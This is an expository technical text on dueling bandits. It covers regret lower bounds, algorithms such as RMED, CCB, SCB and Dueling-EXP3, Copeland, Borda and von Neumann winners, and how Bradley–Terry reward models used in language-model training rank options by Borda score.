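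Komiyama and colleagues worked out how much regret is unavoidable. Their bound applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. As T grows, the ratio of expected strong regret to log T cannot stay below

Σ over i ≠ a* of [ min over j that beat i of (Δ(i) + Δ(j)) / (2 · d(p(i,j), 1/2)) ],

where d(p, 1/2) = p · log(2p) + (1 − p) · log(2(1 − p)) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and a fair coin. It measures how much evidence one duel gives, on average, that i really loses to j.

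The sum has one term for each losing option i, because the learner has to rule out each of them as the Condorcet winner. Only duels against options that beat i can rule it out. Using one such option j alone, this takes about log T / d(p(i,j), 1/2) duels, and each adds (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2 to the regret. The minimum corresponds to the opponent that rules out i with the least total regret.

The proof compares the true matrix with a second one in which i narrowly beats every option that beats it in the true matrix, making i the Condorcet winner. A learner with low regret has to play i against itself almost all the time under the second matrix and almost never under the true one, so it must collect enough evidence to tell the two apart.

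In the three-option example, only A beats B, so B's term is 0.15/(2 × 0.0457), or about 1.64. Both A and B beat C. Ruling out C through duels with A adds about 1.22 · log T to the regret, while duels with B add only 0.91 · log T. The duels with B leave out A, but B beats C so reliably that far fewer are needed. Adding the terms for B and C gives a lower bound of about 2.55 · log T, or 17.6 at 1,000 rounds, compared with RUCB's 27.6 in the run above. The bound is strictly valid only in the limit of large T.

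The reduction in regret is much larger in the four-option example of Komiyama and colleagues. Option 1 beats each of the other three with probability 0.6, and those three form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. Ruling out one of the three by comparing it with option 1 adds about nine times as much regret as comparing it with the option in the cycle that beats it.

The bound is the same when the options have a complete ranking and the learner knows this, so in the long run an algorithm loses nothing by assuming only a Condorcet winner. This is a strong argument for the weaker assumption, although it applies only to the part of regret that grows with log T.

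Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), keeps a running total of the evidence against each option. For option i, it sums n(i,j) · d(p̂(i,j), 1/2) over all opponents j that have won at least half of their duels with i, where p̂ is the observed share of wins. The option with the lowest total is the current guess for the best option. An option remains a candidate as long as its total exceeds the lowest one by no more than log t plus a constant that depends on K. The algorithm therefore stops testing an option when it has gathered about as much evidence as the lower bound requires.

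The versions of RMED differ in how they choose opponents. RMED1 usually plays each contender against the current best guess at the Condorcet winner. It meets the lower bound if the Condorcet winner is the lowest-regret opponent for every other option, which is often nearly true. RMED2 estimates the lowest-regret opponent from the data and occasionally duels every pair to keep the estimate reliable. Komiyama and colleagues believe that RMED2 is optimal but did not prove it. Their proof covers RMED2FH, which requires T in advance. RMED2FH first duels every pair a number of times proportional to log log T, then fixes an opponent for each option and mostly keeps to it. The initial duels add regret that grows more slowly than log T, so the leading term matches the lower bound exactly.

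RMED1 had lower regret than RMED2FH, the version with the proof, on every dataset except the four-option cycle. On those same datasets, it had less than half of RUCB's regret. One of these datasets came from a survey of 5,000 Japanese users about sushi, in which medium-fatty tuna is the Condorcet winner among the 16 most popular kinds. Komiyama and colleagues left out the sets of retrieval functions that had no Condorcet winner, so the results do not show how the algorithms behave when the assumption fails.

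### Identifying the winner with the whole matrix

Some learners only need to identify the winner, so regret along the way doesn't matter. They stop once the probability of error is at most δ, and they are judged by how many duels they use. An earlier algorithm by Maiti and colleagues (2024) needs on the order of log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ(i)² duels, summed over the losing options. This number becomes very large if the winner barely beats some option, even if that option loses badly to a third.

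In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) use the third option instead. As in Komiyama and colleagues' lower bound, a clear defeat by any one opponent is enough to rule an option out. But the learner doesn't know which opponent that is, and with many options, finding it can take more comparisons than confirming the defeat. The lower bound on regret leaves out this search because its contribution becomes negligible compared with log T in the long run.

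Saad and colleagues divide the duels needed to rule out option i into those spent searching for an option that beats it and those spent confirming the result. If s of the K options beat i by a margin of at least m, finding one of them takes about K/(s · m²) duels, because the learner has to look at K/s options on average. Confirming that it beats i takes another log(1/δ)/m². For the option that is hardest to rule out, the number of search duels is also multiplied by log(1/δ). The learner can search for one of the few options that beat i by a large margin, or accept one of the more numerous options that beat it by a smaller margin.

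For example, suppose there are 100 options, the winner beats option i by only 0.01, and ten others beat i by 0.4. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it takes about 10,000 duels to rule out i by dueling it against the winner. Finding one of the ten takes about 62 duels, and confirming that it beats i takes about 6.

The algorithm scores each remaining candidate by searching all K options for an opponent that clearly beats it, and by estimating how it does against the stronger part of the remaining field. It then drops the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats. If it cannot confirm the final candidate, it starts again with more duels. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of duels is never worse than in Maiti and colleagues' bound. Saad and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no learner can avoid the trade-off between search and confirmation.

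### Tree-guided identify-then-exploit

Wang and Ding use the same procedure to find the winner whatever the learner's goal, then adapt the later steps to that goal. With eight options, the procedure starts with option 1 as champion and divides the others into blocks of one, two and four options. Each block holds a knockout tournament, and its winner meets the current champion. In every match, the two options duel repeatedly until one has clearly won. The procedure takes seven matches, whereas matching every pair would take 28.

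The Condorcet winner wins its block and every later match as long as its own matches are decided correctly. Results among the other options, including cycles, don't affect this. Using more duels per match makes errors less likely. The procedure divides the permitted error for the tournaments among the blocks in proportion to their size, which keeps the total number of duels linear in K.

The expected number of duels is of the order of

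K/Δ² · [log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)],

where Δ is the smallest margin between any two options, including two losers. This is a weakness compared with Saad and colleagues' approach, because a near tie between two poor options can hold up a match that has no bearing on the result. If the learner knows a lower limit for the winner's margins, it can cut such matches short.

A learner that only needs to identify the winner can now stop. To keep strong regret low, a learner plays the presumed winner against itself, and if T is known, the regret is of order K/Δ² · [log T + log(1/Δ)]. To keep weak regret low, it leaves the presumed winner in one position and tests it against every other option in turn. If some appear to beat it, the learner runs a new tournament between them and the presumed winner. The permitted error shrinks with each cycle of tests, so the total weak regret stays finite, of order K/Δ²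 · log(1/Δ), however long the learner continues. Wang and Ding's regret is binary, so a round with two nearly perfect options adds as much regret as a round with two terrible ones.

### Getting the same duels twice

Two runs of the same algorithm can proceed very differently. In the RUCB example, C's lucky win in round 102 led to another duel for C in round 103, and a different result might have led to a different pair. When developers use such an algorithm to collect comparisons for a reward model, chance therefore influences which responses the annotators see. Deb and colleagues point out that a good algorithm mostly compares options that are nearly equal, so each outcome is close to a coin toss. They cite a study in which human annotators agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

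Deb and colleagues call an algorithm ρ-replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two runs choose the same pair in every round. The runs use the same internal random numbers, but the outcomes of their duels are independent.

These algorithms build on Beat the Mean. They make decisions only at certain checkpoints, after rounding each option's average record to a grid. Two runs use the same randomly shifted grid, so rounding usually removes small differences between their estimates. If the estimates differ by 0.006 and the grid lines are 0.06 apart, the two runs round to different values only 10% of the time.

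The known regret bounds are much higher for replicable algorithms. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ(i) over the losing options. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of order γ⁸K⁴H/ρ² under relaxed transitivity and K²H/ρ² under strong transitivity. With six options (K = 6) and ρ = 0.25, the factor K²/ρ² is 576. Both results also require a complete ranking and a triangle inequality, while the main advantage of RUCB and RMED is that they need neither. Nobody has shown whether a factor of K² is necessary.

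Deb and colleagues tested the version for strong transitivity on summaries of Wikipedia articles. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote six kinds of summary, at two lengths for each of three audiences (a five-year-old, a humanities student and an expert in the field). A separate instance of the same model judged the duels, playing a humanities student who prefers long summaries. The long summary for humanities students was the Condorcet winner.

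With ρ = 0.25, at least 75% of paired runs should have been identical over all 30,000 rounds, and 79.5% were. Without the rounding, 29% were identical, and with ordinary Beat the Mean, none were. Deb and colleagues used a modified implementation with tuned confidence widths, so the test illustrates the method but does not check the proven bounds. They also told the judge what to prefer, which made a clear winner likely.

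## The view that victories should be counted

When no option beats all the others, a learner can still choose the one with the best record, as in a round-robin sports league. An option's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats with probability above 1/2, and the Copeland winner is the option with the highest score. An option's Borda score is its probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random, and the Borda winner is the option with the highest Borda score.

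Dudík and colleagues give both scores for their five options:

| | Beats | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 2, 4 | 2 | 0.455 |
| **Option 2** | 3, 5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| **Option 3** | 1, 5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| **Option 4** | 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.54 |
| **Option 5** | 1 | 1 | 0.445 |

Option 4 wins under both rules. The Borda scores here include each option's duel against itself, counted as a win probability of 1/2. Excluding these self-duels moves every score 25% further from 1/2, to 0.55 for option 4 and 0.5375 for option 2, but doesn't change the order.

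Both winners always exist, because any finite list of scores has a highest one. Options can tie for first place, as in the three-voter cycle, where each option has one victory and a Borda score of 1/2. Breaking the tie leaves a single option that a company can install.

### Victories or margins

The Copeland rule extends the Condorcet winner to cases where none exists. An option that beats all the others has K − 1 victories, which no other option can match, so the Copeland rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, see good reason to require this property. The Borda rule lacks it, as the example from Deb and colleagues showed.

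The Borda rule uses the size of each winning probability, which the Copeland rule ignores. A victory adds one to the Copeland score whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99. If option 4's chance of beating options 2 and 3 falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its Copeland score drops from 3 to 1, and options 2 and 3 become the joint winners with three victories each. No Borda score moves by more than 0.008. But the Borda ranking can change even when no result is reversed. If option 4 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.58 instead of 0.6, its Borda score falls to 0.532, just below their 0.534, while it remains the Copeland winner.

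The Copeland and Borda rules often disagree. Zoghi and colleagues sampled preference matrices from simulated search data, and the two rules' winners overlapped in only 51.49% of them. Both winners also depend on which options are listed, and adding exact copies of an option can change either one.

Under either rule, the winner can still lose to another option. Option 1 beats option 4 in three duels out of four, so a company that installs option 4 gets a search function that most users would trade for option 1. But every option in this table loses to at least one other, and option 4 loses to the fewest.

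### Copeland regret and Copeland Confidence Bound

Let c(i) be option i's Copeland score divided by K − 1, and let c* be the highest such value. If the learner plays i against j, the Copeland regret of that round is

c* − (c(i) + c(j))/2.

Zoghi and colleagues use twice this amount. In the five-option example, option 4 has c = 0.75 and option 5 has c = 0.25, so a duel between them adds 0.25 to the regret. Playing option 4 against itself adds nothing, even though three quarters of users prefer option 1. Copeland regret counts how many opponents each option beats, so it does not directly measure how many users were dissatisfied.

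Zoghi and colleagues' first algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), adapts RUCB to this goal. In most rounds it follows four steps:

1. For every pair, compute an upper and a lower estimate of p(i,j), which are the observed share of wins plus and minus the bonus that RUCB uses.
2. For every option, count its possible victories (upper estimate at least 1/2) and its proven victories (lower estimate at least 1/2).
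3. Choose a champion from the options with the most possible victories. The algorithm favors a shortlist of likely winners, and it removes an option from the list when another has more proven victories than that option has possible ones.
4. Choose an opponent whose result against the champion is still open, meaning that 1/2 lies between the two estimates. If no result is open, the champion duels itself.

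RUCB picks the opponent most likely to beat the champion. That would waste duels here, because some opponents can beat a Copeland winner more often than not, and repeating those duels does not change its score. CCB therefore skips opponents that have already clearly beaten the champion.

For example, suppose the learner has held 1,440 duels among the five options. Option 4 has won 210 of 350 duels against each of options 2 and 3. Option 5 has won 39 of 40 against option 1, and each of the other seven pairs has met 100 times, with the stronger option winning 75. With α = 0.51, the bonus for a pair that has met 350 times is 0.103, so option 4's chance of beating either option 2 or option 3 could be anywhere from 0.497 to 0.703. Because that range includes 0.5, option 4 may not be the stronger option in those two pairs. The stronger option is clear in the other eight.

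Options 2, 3 and 4 each have three possible victories, so any of them can be champion. Whichever the algorithm picks, the next duel is between option 4 and either option 2 or option 3, so it tests one of the two open results. If option 4 continues to win 60% of the time, about two dozen more duels with each opponent will settle both results, and option 4 will then duel itself.

By that stage every option clearly loses to at least one other, so RUCB would have no candidate for champion and would draw one at random in every round. When Zoghi and colleagues ran experiments on five retrieval functions without a Condorcet winner, RUCB's regret consequently grew in proportion to the number of rounds. CCB had the lowest regret of all the algorithms they tested.

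The expected regret of CCB is at most of order

(K² + (C + L) · K · log T) / Δ²,

provided that no pair is exactly tied. C is the number of Copeland winners, and L is the number of options that beat each of them. In the five-option example, both are 1. C appears because the algorithm may use any of the winners as champion, and each has to meet all the losing options. L appears because one defeat no longer rules an option out. If the winner has L defeats, the learner must show that every other option has at least L + 1. CCB keeps a list of L + 1 strong opponents for each losing option and prefers to test it against those, which is why log T comes with a factor of K instead of K².

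Δ is the smallest margin that the learner has to resolve. It can be much larger than the smallest margin in the matrix, because a near tie between two poor options does not affect the result. For the full set of 136 retrieval functions in the search data, using the matrix's smallest margin instead of Δ would make the bound 1,419 times as large.

### Scalable Copeland Bandits

The K² term in CCB's bound does not grow with T, but it can dominate when there are many options. With 200 options, K log T does not reach K² until T is about 10⁸⁷. Zoghi and colleagues designed a second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), to remove this term.

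SCB turns the Copeland score into the reward of an ordinary bandit problem. To sample the reward of option i, it draws an opponent at random and repeats the duel until one of the two has clearly won. The reward is 1 if i won and 0 otherwise, so its average is c(i). A standard elimination algorithm can then search for the option with the highest average. SCB runs in phases of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 rounds and so on. In each phase, it searches again and then plays the option it finds against itself for the remaining rounds.

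Most options drop out after few samples, because only a few can be close to the top. If no option in a group of n has more than d defeats, the group has at most nd defeats in total. The pairs within the group alone produce n(n − 1)/2 defeats, so n is at most 2d + 1. The winners have L defeats each, so their number C is at most 2L + 1. The three-voter cycle reaches this limit, with three winners that have one defeat each.

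SCB's regret is at most of order K · (L + log K) · log T / Δ_min², where Δ_min is now the smallest margin between any two options, because it has to settle every match it starts, even a near tie between two losers that CCB could ignore. SCB had far lower regret than CCB in a simulation with 500 options, three of which formed a cycle and had 498 victories each, but CCB did better on the five retrieval functions.

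### What it takes to confirm a Copeland winner

*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) determined how much regret is unavoidable. A learner has to establish that the winner has few defeats and that each rival has at least as many. If a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to exist, it is enough to establish that each rival has at least one defeat, because only one option can have none.

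In the earlier four-option example, option 1 narrowly beats three options that form a cycle. A learner that knows a Condorcet winner exists can rule out options 2, 3 and 4 using only duels within the cycle, about 2.7 · log T for each pair. Without this assumption, the learner can conclude from the same duels only that each of the three loses to at least one other option. Option 1 might still lose to options 2 and 3, in which case it would have two defeats and they would have one each. To exclude this possibility, the learner needs a combined total of about 50 · log T duels between option 1 and options 2 and 3.

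In general, Komiyama and colleagues consider every set of results whose reversal would give a rival fewer defeats than the supposed winner. For each such set, the lower bound requires

Σ n(i,j) · d(p(i,j), 1/2) ≥ log T,

up to terms that become negligible for large T. The sum runs over the pairs in the set, n(i,j) is the expected number of duels between i and j, and d is the KL divergence used for the Condorcet bound. The lowest possible regret is the cheapest combination of duels that satisfies all these conditions at once.

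This lower bound is more favorable to the learner than CCB's bound suggests. The number of Copeland winners, C, does not add to the regret, because the learner needs to confirm only one of them. The number of defeats, L, matters when many rivals have almost as good a record as the winner. But an average option loses to about half of the others, so most rivals are usually far behind the winner and L drops out of the leading term.

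Their algorithm CW-RMED matches the lower bound for large T if a single combination of duels has the lowest regret. Finding that combination requires solving an optimization problem whose number of conditions grows exponentially with K. A faster version, ECW-RMED, simplifies the problem by fully confirming each of the winner's victories. It matches the bound when there are at least two Copeland winners and is often close otherwise. However, Komiyama and colleagues constructed a five-option matrix for which its leading constant is over 100 times the optimal one.

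On random selections of 16 retrieval functions, the constant in front of log T averaged about 670 for the lower bound, 730 for ECW-RMED and 880,000 for CCB. The difference in simulations was much smaller than these bounds imply, with CCB having a little over three times the regret of ECW-RMED on 16 functions without a Condorcet winner. RMED1, which assumes a Condorcet winner, did best on the search data when one existed but had high regret when there was none.

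Other rules also use only who beats whom. *Dueling Bandits: Beyond Condorcet Winners to General Tournament Solutions* (Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2016) gives algorithms with regret of order log T for several of them. The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it. The uncovered set is stricter, and contains an option only if it beats each other option directly or beats something that beats that option. In the five-option example, the top cycle contains all five and the uncovered set contains options 1, 3 and 4. These rules make fewer contestable choices than the Copeland rule, but they often leave the learner with several options.

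### Why low Borda regret is hard

Finding the Borda winner through duels against random opponents is simple, but it adds regret because those opponents are often poor options. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) defines the regret of a round as the highest Borda score minus the average score of the two options played, and shows that this added regret cannot always be avoided.

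Saha and colleagues allow the preference matrix to change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on the learner's choices. One of their examples is film recommendation, where tastes can shift with the day and the hour. Requiring the same Condorcet winner in every round would defeat the purpose of such a model. Borda scores still make sense because the learner can add them up over time and define the best option as the one with the highest total.

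Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, maintains a probability q(i) for each option. In every round it draws both options independently from these probabilities. If i is the left option and beats j, the algorithm credits i with

1 / (K · q(i) · q(j)),

and otherwise i receives nothing. Dividing by the probability of drawing the pair gives rare pairs more weight, so on average the credit equals the Borda score, with self-duels included. For example, if all five options have probability 0.2, a win is worth 5 points. Option 4 is on the left in one round out of five and then wins 54% of the time, so it averages 0.54 points per round. The algorithm raises the probabilities of options with high total credit exponentially and reserves a small share for uniform exploration.

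The expected regret is at most 6 · (K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Halving the regret per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds. In ordinary bandit problems with changing rewards, regret grows like √T, so four times as many rounds are enough.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. To prove this, Saha and colleagues split the options into a good half and a bad half. Options within the same half are evenly matched. Each good option beats each bad one with probability 0.9, except for one slightly better option that wins with probability 0.9 + ε. The learner can't identify this option from duels between good options, so it has to play good options against bad ones. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, and the learner needs on the order of K/ε² of them. If it settles on another good option instead, its regret is of order εT. The two regrets are roughly equal when ε is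 about (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

Ignoring constants, this is about 21,500 for ten options and a million rounds, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT) in an ordinary bandit problem. The matrix in the proof stays fixed, so changing preferences do not cause the higher regret. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) gives a similar result for fixed preferences governed by d parameters, with worst-case regret at least of order d^(2/3) · T^(2/3).

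Regret grows much more slowly if the best option always has a clear lead. When its average Borda score exceeds every other option's by at least Δ, a second algorithm by Saha and colleagues has regret of order K/Δ² · log(KT). The algorithm duels random pairs until one option is clearly ahead, then plays that option against itself. An ordinary bandit problem would have K/Δ instead of K/Δ². In the five-option example, option 4 leads by 0.0125 when self-duels are excluded, so K/Δ² is 32,000 and K/Δ is 400.

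The regret bounds for CCB and SCB are logarithmic, but they also depend on the margins, so they do not show that Copeland winners are easier to learn. Saha and colleagues note that a learner cannot find the Copeland winner without assuming some minimum margin. When a win probability crosses 1/2, the Copeland score changes by a whole victory, however small the change in probability. The Borda score changes only slightly, so a learner that confuses two nearly equal options loses little.

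### What a reward model selects

The Borda rule also describes what happens when developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to preferences that no utility can explain. Suppose that annotators compare every pair of K options equally often and in large numbers, and that the model can assign any reward r(i) to each option. For each pair, maximum likelihood adds up

p(i,j) · log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + p(j,i) · log σ(r(j) − r(i)).

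The derivative of this expression with respect to r(i) is p(i,j) − σ(r(i) − r(j)), the actual share of wins minus the predicted one. At the best fit, these differences must sum to zero over all of i's opponents, which gives

Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ p(i,j), with both sums over j.

The fitted model therefore predicts each option's total share of wins correctly, even if its prediction for every pair is wrong. Including a self-duel adds 1/2 to both sides and makes the right-hand side K times the Borda score. The left-hand side is then F(r(i)), where F(x) = Σ σ(x − r(j)). Because F increases with x, the fitted rewards rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

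For the five options, the fitted rewards are about −0.18, 0.12, 0.12, 0.16 and −0.22. Option 4 comes first, as the Borda rule requires. The model predicts that option 4 beats option 1 in 58% of duels, but option 4 wins only 25%. The model also predicts that option 5 beats option 1 in 49% of duels, when the true figure is 97.5%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this equivalence for hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model does not observe, such as who the annotator is. If annotators with different tastes supply the comparisons, the reward model combines their preferences by the Borda rule, even though no one chose that rule. The equivalence does not show whether this is a fair way to combine them.

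The result depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare options 1 and 4 ten times as often as any other pair, the fitted order puts option 1 first and option 4 last. In language model training, the two responses are often drawn from the same model. If the draws are independent, the same derivation shows that the reward ranks responses by their chance of beating another draw from that model. A response's rank can therefore change when developers draw the compared responses from a different model, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

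Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, liken reward models to Copeland winners instead. But their formula for the Copeland winner sums the preferences in each row of the matrix, which in general is the Borda rule. The two rules agree in their example because every duel there has either a certain winner or even odds, so all victories have the same margin.

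Swamy and colleagues also warn that when two options have nearly equal rewards, noise in the data can determine which one ranks higher. Option 4's reward is only 0.04 above option 2's. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so option 2 could easily rank first by chance. A policy trained only to maximize the reward would then always choose option 2.

More data would remove this error but not the gap between the Borda and Condorcet rules. In the example from Deb and colleagues, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally frequent, ranks B above A because B beats C so often. A policy that maximizes this reward always produces B, even though annotators prefer A in 55% of direct comparisons with B.

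## The view that the best choice is a lottery

Every option in the five-option table loses at least three quarters of its duels against some other option, so any rule that names a single winner names one with a serious weakness. A lottery can avoid this. Suppose a search engine draws option 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability for every query. Its chance of beating a given opponent is the average of the first three entries in that opponent's column:

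| Opponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the lottery wins** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.508 |

No option has an edge over this lottery. Dudík and colleagues call such a lottery a von Neumann winner. A probability distribution w over the options is a von Neumann winner if, for every option b,

Σ w(a) · p(a,b) ≥ 1/2, with the sum over all options a.

An opponent gains nothing by randomizing too, because an average of numbers that are all at least 1/2 is itself at least 1/2.

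The guarantee holds only on average over the draws. For a third of the queries, the search engine shows option 1, which loses to option 5 in 39 duels out of 40. Options 2 and 3 make up for this because each beats option 5 in three duels out of four. The guarantee also assumes that the opponent doesn't know the outcome of the draw.

Option 4, the winner under both the Copeland and the Borda rule, has a probability of zero in this lottery. If the search engine showed option 4 for 10% of queries and divided the rest equally among the first three, the lottery's chance of beating option 1 would drop from 50% to 47.5%. Changing the balance among the other options cannot fix this. Two von Neumann winners must tie with each other, because neither may lose to the other. The lottery above beats options 4 and 5, so it would beat any lottery that included either of them. Any unequal split among options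 1, 2 and 3 would lose to one of those three, so the table has no other von Neumann winner.

If a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that option, since any other lottery would lose to it.

### An idea from voting theory

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed such lotteries, which voting theorists call maximal lotteries, as a voting rule in 1965. Peter Fishburn made them more widely known with *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). Economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have since rediscovered the rule several times. Dudík and colleagues brought it to dueling bandits in 2015 and called the winning lottery a von Neumann winner, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

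When three options form a cycle, the lottery picks each option with probability proportional to the margin in the duel between the other two. Suppose that two voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The margins over 0.5 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the lottery picks A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each.

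B is the Borda winner here, but the lottery gives A the highest probability. This is because only C beats A, and an opponent who picks C risks a heavy loss to B.

A voter can also lower an option's probability by ranking it higher. Suppose that one of the two voters with the ranking B, C, A had originally ranked the options C, B, A. All three margins would then have been 0.1, and each option would have had a probability of one third. When this voter moves B up to first place, B's probability falls to 20%. Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity. Still, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies certain other sets of axioms.

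### Why a winner always exists

Let V(w,u) be the expected margin of lottery w over lottery u, and let v be the value of the game. By the minimax theorem,

v = max over w of (min over u of V(w,u)) = min over u of (max over w of V(w,u)).

Swapping the two players reverses the sign of the margin, so V(w,u) = −V(u,w). The right-hand expression therefore equals

−max over u of (min over w of V(u,w)).

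Apart from the minus sign, this is the middle expression with u and w exchanged, so it equals −v. Hence v = −v, so v = 0. Some lottery w attains the maximum in the middle expression. Its expected margin is therefore at least zero against every opponent, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

The proof requires only a finite number of options and the rule p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, so it holds without transitivity, a hidden utility or a minimum margin.

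Anyone who knows the whole preference matrix can find the winner by linear programming, a method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program finds probabilities w(a) and the largest number v such that the lottery's expected margin over every option is at least v. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of options.

According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), a dueling bandit has a Condorcet winner exactly when its game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose a single option with certainty.

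### Copies of an option

Dudík and colleagues argue that the lottery extends the Condorcet winner more naturally than the Copeland rule does, partly because adding copies of an option can change the Copeland winners.

In their example with eight options, options 1, 2 and 3 each beat the other five. These three also form a cycle in which 1 always beats 2, 2 always beats 3, and 3 always beats 1. All three are Copeland winners with six victories each, and the von Neumann winner assigns each of them probability 1/3.

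Now someone adds an exact copy of option 1 to the list. The copy ties with the original, so the Copeland score needs a rule for ties. Three versions seem reasonable:

| | Victories | Victories plus ties | Victories minus defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1 and its copy** | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| **Option 2** | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| **Option 3** | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Option 3 wins alone under the first and third versions, and ties for first with option 1 and its copy under the second. Option 2 is no longer a winner under any version, although no user has changed their mind. Option 3 benefits because its victory over option 1 now counts twice.

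The von Neumann winner still draws options 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each, and it can divide the remaining third between option 1 and its copy in any proportion. There are now many von Neumann winners instead of one, but users see each result just as often under any of them, and the guarantee is unchanged.

Copies may be rare in a short list of search functions, but large sets of policies often contain many that behave identically. Two decision trees, for example, can test different features and still make the same choice every time. Dudík and colleagues therefore consider this property crucial in the contextual setting.

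### Lotteries over policies

Policies can also be compared in duels, so a set of policies has its own preference matrix. A contextual von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over policies that beats or ties every policy in the set. The learner draws a policy from this distribution and follows it for the current context. The existence proof applies unchanged, with policies in place of options.

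The guarantee covers only the policies in the set. Suppose three equally frequent queries replace the three voters in the earlier cycle. A ranks first for the first query, B for the second and C for the third, and the higher-ranked option always wins. If the set contains only the policies "always A", "always B" and "always C", the von Neumann winner draws each with probability 1/3.

If the set also includes the policy that shows the top-ranked option for each query, the lottery is no longer the best choice. Against "always A", this policy ties on the first query and wins on the other two, so it wins five duels out of six on average. It does equally well against the other two policies, so it is the Condorcet winner of the larger set.

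If the set contains every possible policy, the learner can treat each context separately and draw from the von Neumann winner of that context's matrix. This rule beats or ties any policy because it does so in every context. With many contexts, however, the learner has too few duels in each one. Dudík and colleagues therefore work with a limited set Π of N policies, such as all decision trees of a certain size, where N may be very large.

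### Regret against the best policy in hindsight

To define regret without a Condorcet winner, Dudík and colleagues compare the learner's record with whichever policy would have done best against it. Let m(a,b) be the margin of a over b. If the learner plays a(t) and b(t) in context x(t), the regret after T rounds is

R = max over π in Π of Σ [m(π(x(t)), a(t)) + m(π(x(t)), b(t))] / 2, summed over the rounds t.

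The preference matrix, and so the margin, may differ from round to round. Dudík and colleagues use twice this amount.

When a Condorcet winner exists, this regret is never lower than strong regret, because the Condorcet winner is one of the candidates in the maximum. It can be higher, as in the example from Deb and colleagues, where A beats C by 0.30 and B beats C by 0.45. A learner that plays C against itself 100 times has a strong regret of 30, but a regret of 45 against B, the best opponent in hindsight. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the two measures agree.

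For a fixed preference matrix, low regret is enough to find a von Neumann winner. Let w̄ be the mixture of everything the learner has played, so that w̄(b) is option b's share of the 2T places in the duels. For any option c,

Σ [m(c, a(t)) + m(c, b(t))] / 2 = T · Σ w̄(b) · m(c,b),

where the first sum runs over rounds and the second over options. The left side is at most R, so c's average margin over the mixture is at most R/T. In other words, the mixture beats every option with probability at least 1/2 − R/T, which makes it an approximate von Neumann winner with error R/T. A learner with a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds has a mixture that wins at least 48% of its duels against any opponent.

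This result applies to all the learner's choices taken together, not to its most recent ones. A learner could play option 1 of the five-option table against itself for the first third of the rounds, option 2 for the second third and option 3 for the last. The mixture of its choices over all rounds would be the von Neumann winner and its final regret would be zero, even though in every round at least three quarters of users would have preferred some other option.

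A learner that knows the von Neumann winner and draws both options from it in every round can have a higher regret than that. After 10,000 rounds its regret would average about 15, because by chance the three options would come up slightly unequally and some option would have done slightly better in hindsight. These imbalances grow like √T.

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proposes a stricter measure, best-response regret, which compares the learner's current probabilities in each round with the strongest reply to them in that context. The learner that plays options 1, 2 and 3 in turn would have an average regret of 0.325 per round, and one that always draws from the von Neumann winner would have none. The paper proves that low best-response regret implies low regret in the sense of Dudík and colleagues,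 up to a term of order √T that also depends on the number of policies.

### Two learners that spar

Ailon and colleagues proposed a heuristic called Sparring, in which two ordinary bandit algorithms each choose one side of every duel. The algorithm whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Proving that Sparring works was difficult because each algorithm's rewards depend on what the other is doing. An option's average reward can therefore shift, while proofs for algorithms such as UCB require it to be stable. Ailon and colleagues could not rule out that both algorithms might get stuck on poor options.

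Dudík and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing bandit algorithms that need no stable averages. Exp4.P, which Beygelzimer and colleagues published in 2011, works even if an adversary sets the rewards after watching all previous rounds. It keeps track of every policy in the set and favors those that would have done well so far. Two copies of it play as follows:

1. The learner observes the context.
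2. Each copy chooses an option without seeing the other's choice.
3. The two options duel. The outcome r is +1 if the first copy's option wins and −1 if it loses.
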